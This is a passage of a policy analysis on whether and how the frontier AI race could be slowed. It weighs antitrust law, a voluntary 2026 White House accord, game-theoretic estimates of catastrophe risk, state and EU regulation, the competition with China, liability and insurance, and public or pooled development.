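Rivals have agreed to hold back before. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California drew up precautions for new methods of combining DNA. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific rivals sometimes do.

Companies also face a legal problem that the biologists didn't. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a joint delay of new models could look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a delay would be legal, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Amodei has called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

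The suspicion has some basis. Each new model costs more than the last, so developers that agreed to build fewer could become profitable sooner, as Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, has argued. Customers would wait longer for better products, and some of the companies' gain could come at customers' expense.

Joint safety standards are easier to defend. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards against the harm to competition, instead of condemning them outright. He would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

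Government involvement could protect companies from antitrust suits, which is one reason to appeal to Washington. Employees of AI developers did so in July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatures by September but gives companies no such protection itself.

### Audits that leave speed alone

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI. It leaves open whether to turn these steps into law later.

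Gan expects the accord to reduce risk only by improving safety work, since it doesn't change what a developer gains by finishing early. To estimate how much this could achieve, he raised safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power. The racing developers responded by putting the remaining 75% into capability research, which left none for customers. This shortened the race from 18 months to about 16 and cancelled part of the benefit of the extra safety work.

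| Gan's main scenario | Safety's share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 5% | 75% |
| Three developers race, with more safety research | 25% | 53.6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 5% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 5% | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with more safety research and no limit on the delay | 25% | 4.1% |

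The common rule reduces the danger far more because it removes the advantage of finishing first. With safety research at 5%, it stretches development from 18 months to 69. Even if the rule could add only a year, it would reduce the danger more than multiplying safety research by five during a race would.

The size of the benefit depends on how risky Gan assumes racing is. If he assumes a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A delay of more than four years would also postpone any medicines and other benefits AI might bring, and Gan leaves most of these benefits out of his calculation.

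He also doesn't model how an audit works. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a board to stop a release, even though the accord doesn't require the board to do so.

### Laws in force and laws proposed

Laws can bind a company that would rather not cooperate, but the penalties have to be large enough to matter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may still influence developers by letting customers and journalists see when they break their promises.

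The European Union's AI Act is harsher, and since August 2026 it has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% would be about $2 billion, less than the roughly $3 billion in quarterly revenue it might lose by delaying a new model for a month. The fine alone therefore might not deter a company that expected to gain more by hurrying. But the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost the developer much more.

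The American federal government has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees them as a change from Trump's earlier hands-off policy. The same month, a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has no legal force, included sections on transparency, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers.

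In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to go further. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before they use a model internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would also work inside companies, as bank supervisors do. The law would limit the speed of development, preferably by forbidding companies to train or release models above a given capability level without the required safeguards. States could still impose stricter rules, and companies that followed the rules would remain liable for harm.

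Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Suppose a developer trains a new model every 120 days and immediately uses each one to help build the next. A 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to 195 days if the developer couldn't start the next model without using the last one. It could still use older models for much of the work, so the actual delay would probably be shorter. Unlike an audit, this rule would slow every covered developer, which matters most in Gan's model.

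OpenAI's proposal is less specific about enforcement. Altman and Brockman want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before moving to each higher level of capability. They would first test whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They suggest measuring capability partly by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which would make it hard to use in a common rule.

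UA.News points out that the proposal also doesn't say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A developer could therefore support it and still gain by cheating.

Neither proposal is law. The Business Times says public concern and Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, but in September Trump rejected a slowdown.

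### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win favourable regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, has argued that developers with large legal teams would write the rules. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but not about how to control the officials who could shut it down.

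The danger is greatest with rules that cost every company the same amount. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Amodei says the law should cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups. But he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins, and their decision will determine whether the rules cover developers of open models.

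A speed limit that applies only to the most capable models can hold back the leading companies while others catch up, so a leader has less selfish reason to lobby for it. A leader could still benefit by spending less on the race. UChicago Harris points out that firms may support common rules because these relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A rule can therefore suit the companies and also reduce the danger.

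The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is a typical case of companies capturing their regulator. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and that businesses lose influence when the public cares about an issue. But lobbying still affects the details of legislation. In October, after a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, one of the company's main lobbyists promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal law would override state laws.

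### Would China carry on?

An American limit on the speed of AI development wouldn't bind Chinese developers. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". Homeland Security News Wire reports that Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But the common rule in Gan's scenario adds 51 months, and even the version limited to 12 months would use up the whole lead. Gan models only American developers, so his 5.8% doesn't apply to the United States acting alone while Chinese developers keep racing.

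Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if the Americans did, because some of them learn from American research or train their models on American models' answers. Amodei wants to stop unauthorised copying of this kind, protect models from theft and restrict exports of advanced chips. In his November essay he supported three export bills that lawmakers were trying to add to a defence bill that has to pass by the end of the year. If such controls lengthened the American lead, they would give American developers more time to be careful. They might also make China less willing to negotiate.

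A long slowdown would need China's agreement. The Chinese government would also lose from a global catastrophe, so the same reasoning could apply to countries as to companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China with the kind of game theory that strategists developed for nuclear weapons. Fudenberg and Koh also think their results might apply to the two countries. If so, cooperation would require both governments to consider the danger serious and to detect cheating quickly. They can't rely on a common regulator or court. One proposal cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is for each country to deter the other by threatening to sabotage its data centres, but this could itself start a conflict.

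### Liability and insurance

Liability can work even if rivals make no agreement, because a company that had to pay the victims of its failures would have a reason to be careful whatever its rivals did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this effect in a race to release a powerful AI system. Suppose the system costs 10 to build and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first developer to release it gets 80% of its value and the follower gets 20%, but if it is unsafe, each loses 100. According to formulas in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026), developers will rush to release the system once it is worth about 21, although the first developer expects to lose money until it is worth about 47. The possible loss of 100 doesn't deter them, because each would suffer it whoever went first.

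If the developer that releases an unsafe system must also pay its victims 62.5, being first becomes less attractive, because its rival doesn't share this cost. Adding the payment to the same formulas delays the rush until the system is worth 47. But if the developer could pay only 30 before going bankrupt, the rush would begin at about 33, however much it owed them.

Shavell's analysis implies that bankruptcy makes liability a weak deterrent against the worst disasters. If a disaster killed everyone, there would also be no courts to enforce liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could still help, because smaller accidents and existential ones would come from the same failure to control AI. A developer that delayed a release to avoid an accident it could pay for would then also reduce the risk of one it couldn't. This depends on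 the two kinds of accident sharing a cause.

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before anything went wrong. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. Insuring against all of that damage would cost at least $200 million a year. If better safeguards halved the risk, the developer could save $100 million a year, and the insurer would have a reason to check that the safeguards worked. But if the policy paid out at most $5 billion, it would cost about $5 million a year, and the safeguards would save only $2.5 million. Insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price.

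The American nuclear industry shows how companies can share large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others can be required to help compensate the victims, up to a total of more than $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to want the others to be careful. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another. But the Act also limits the industry's liability, so victims or taxpayers could have to bear any losses above the limit.

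### Fewer developers, public projects and shared research

Mergers would reduce the number of companies competing to build AGI. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, though OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

A monopoly wouldn't remove the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm without an active rival keeps improving its technology until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain. The firm ignores the harm to everyone else, as any company might. A single developer would also have enormous power over its customers and perhaps over governments.

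Governments might limit the number of developers and give the remaining ones more computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can work on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value and more resources make it less safe. Subsidised computing could therefore help in a market of two or three developers and do harm in a crowded one, but nobody knows the critical number for the real market.

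A public project could put safety ahead of speed because it wouldn't need to make a profit. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a cautious public developer can also make private ones more careful. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. But a government that wanted to beat China might tell its developer to hurry, and the project would then add another competitor to the race.

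Kapelko proposes a voluntary organisation that would help developers share computing power and data. It would charge them a fee based on the danger of faster development and spend the money on safety research. The plan could backfire if that research also made models more capable, since each deal would then speed up development. It would also need to comply with antitrust law.

Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No developer could then get ahead of the others. Each would also have to take the whole danger into account, because its research would advance everyone's models. In Gan's model, the developers would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

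Real companies would have good reasons to publish late or keep their best work private, and even a short delay would restore their lead. Complete openness would also give the findings to foreign developers and to people who want to use AI for attacks. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of his calculation, although American politicians cite them as the main reason for not slowing down.
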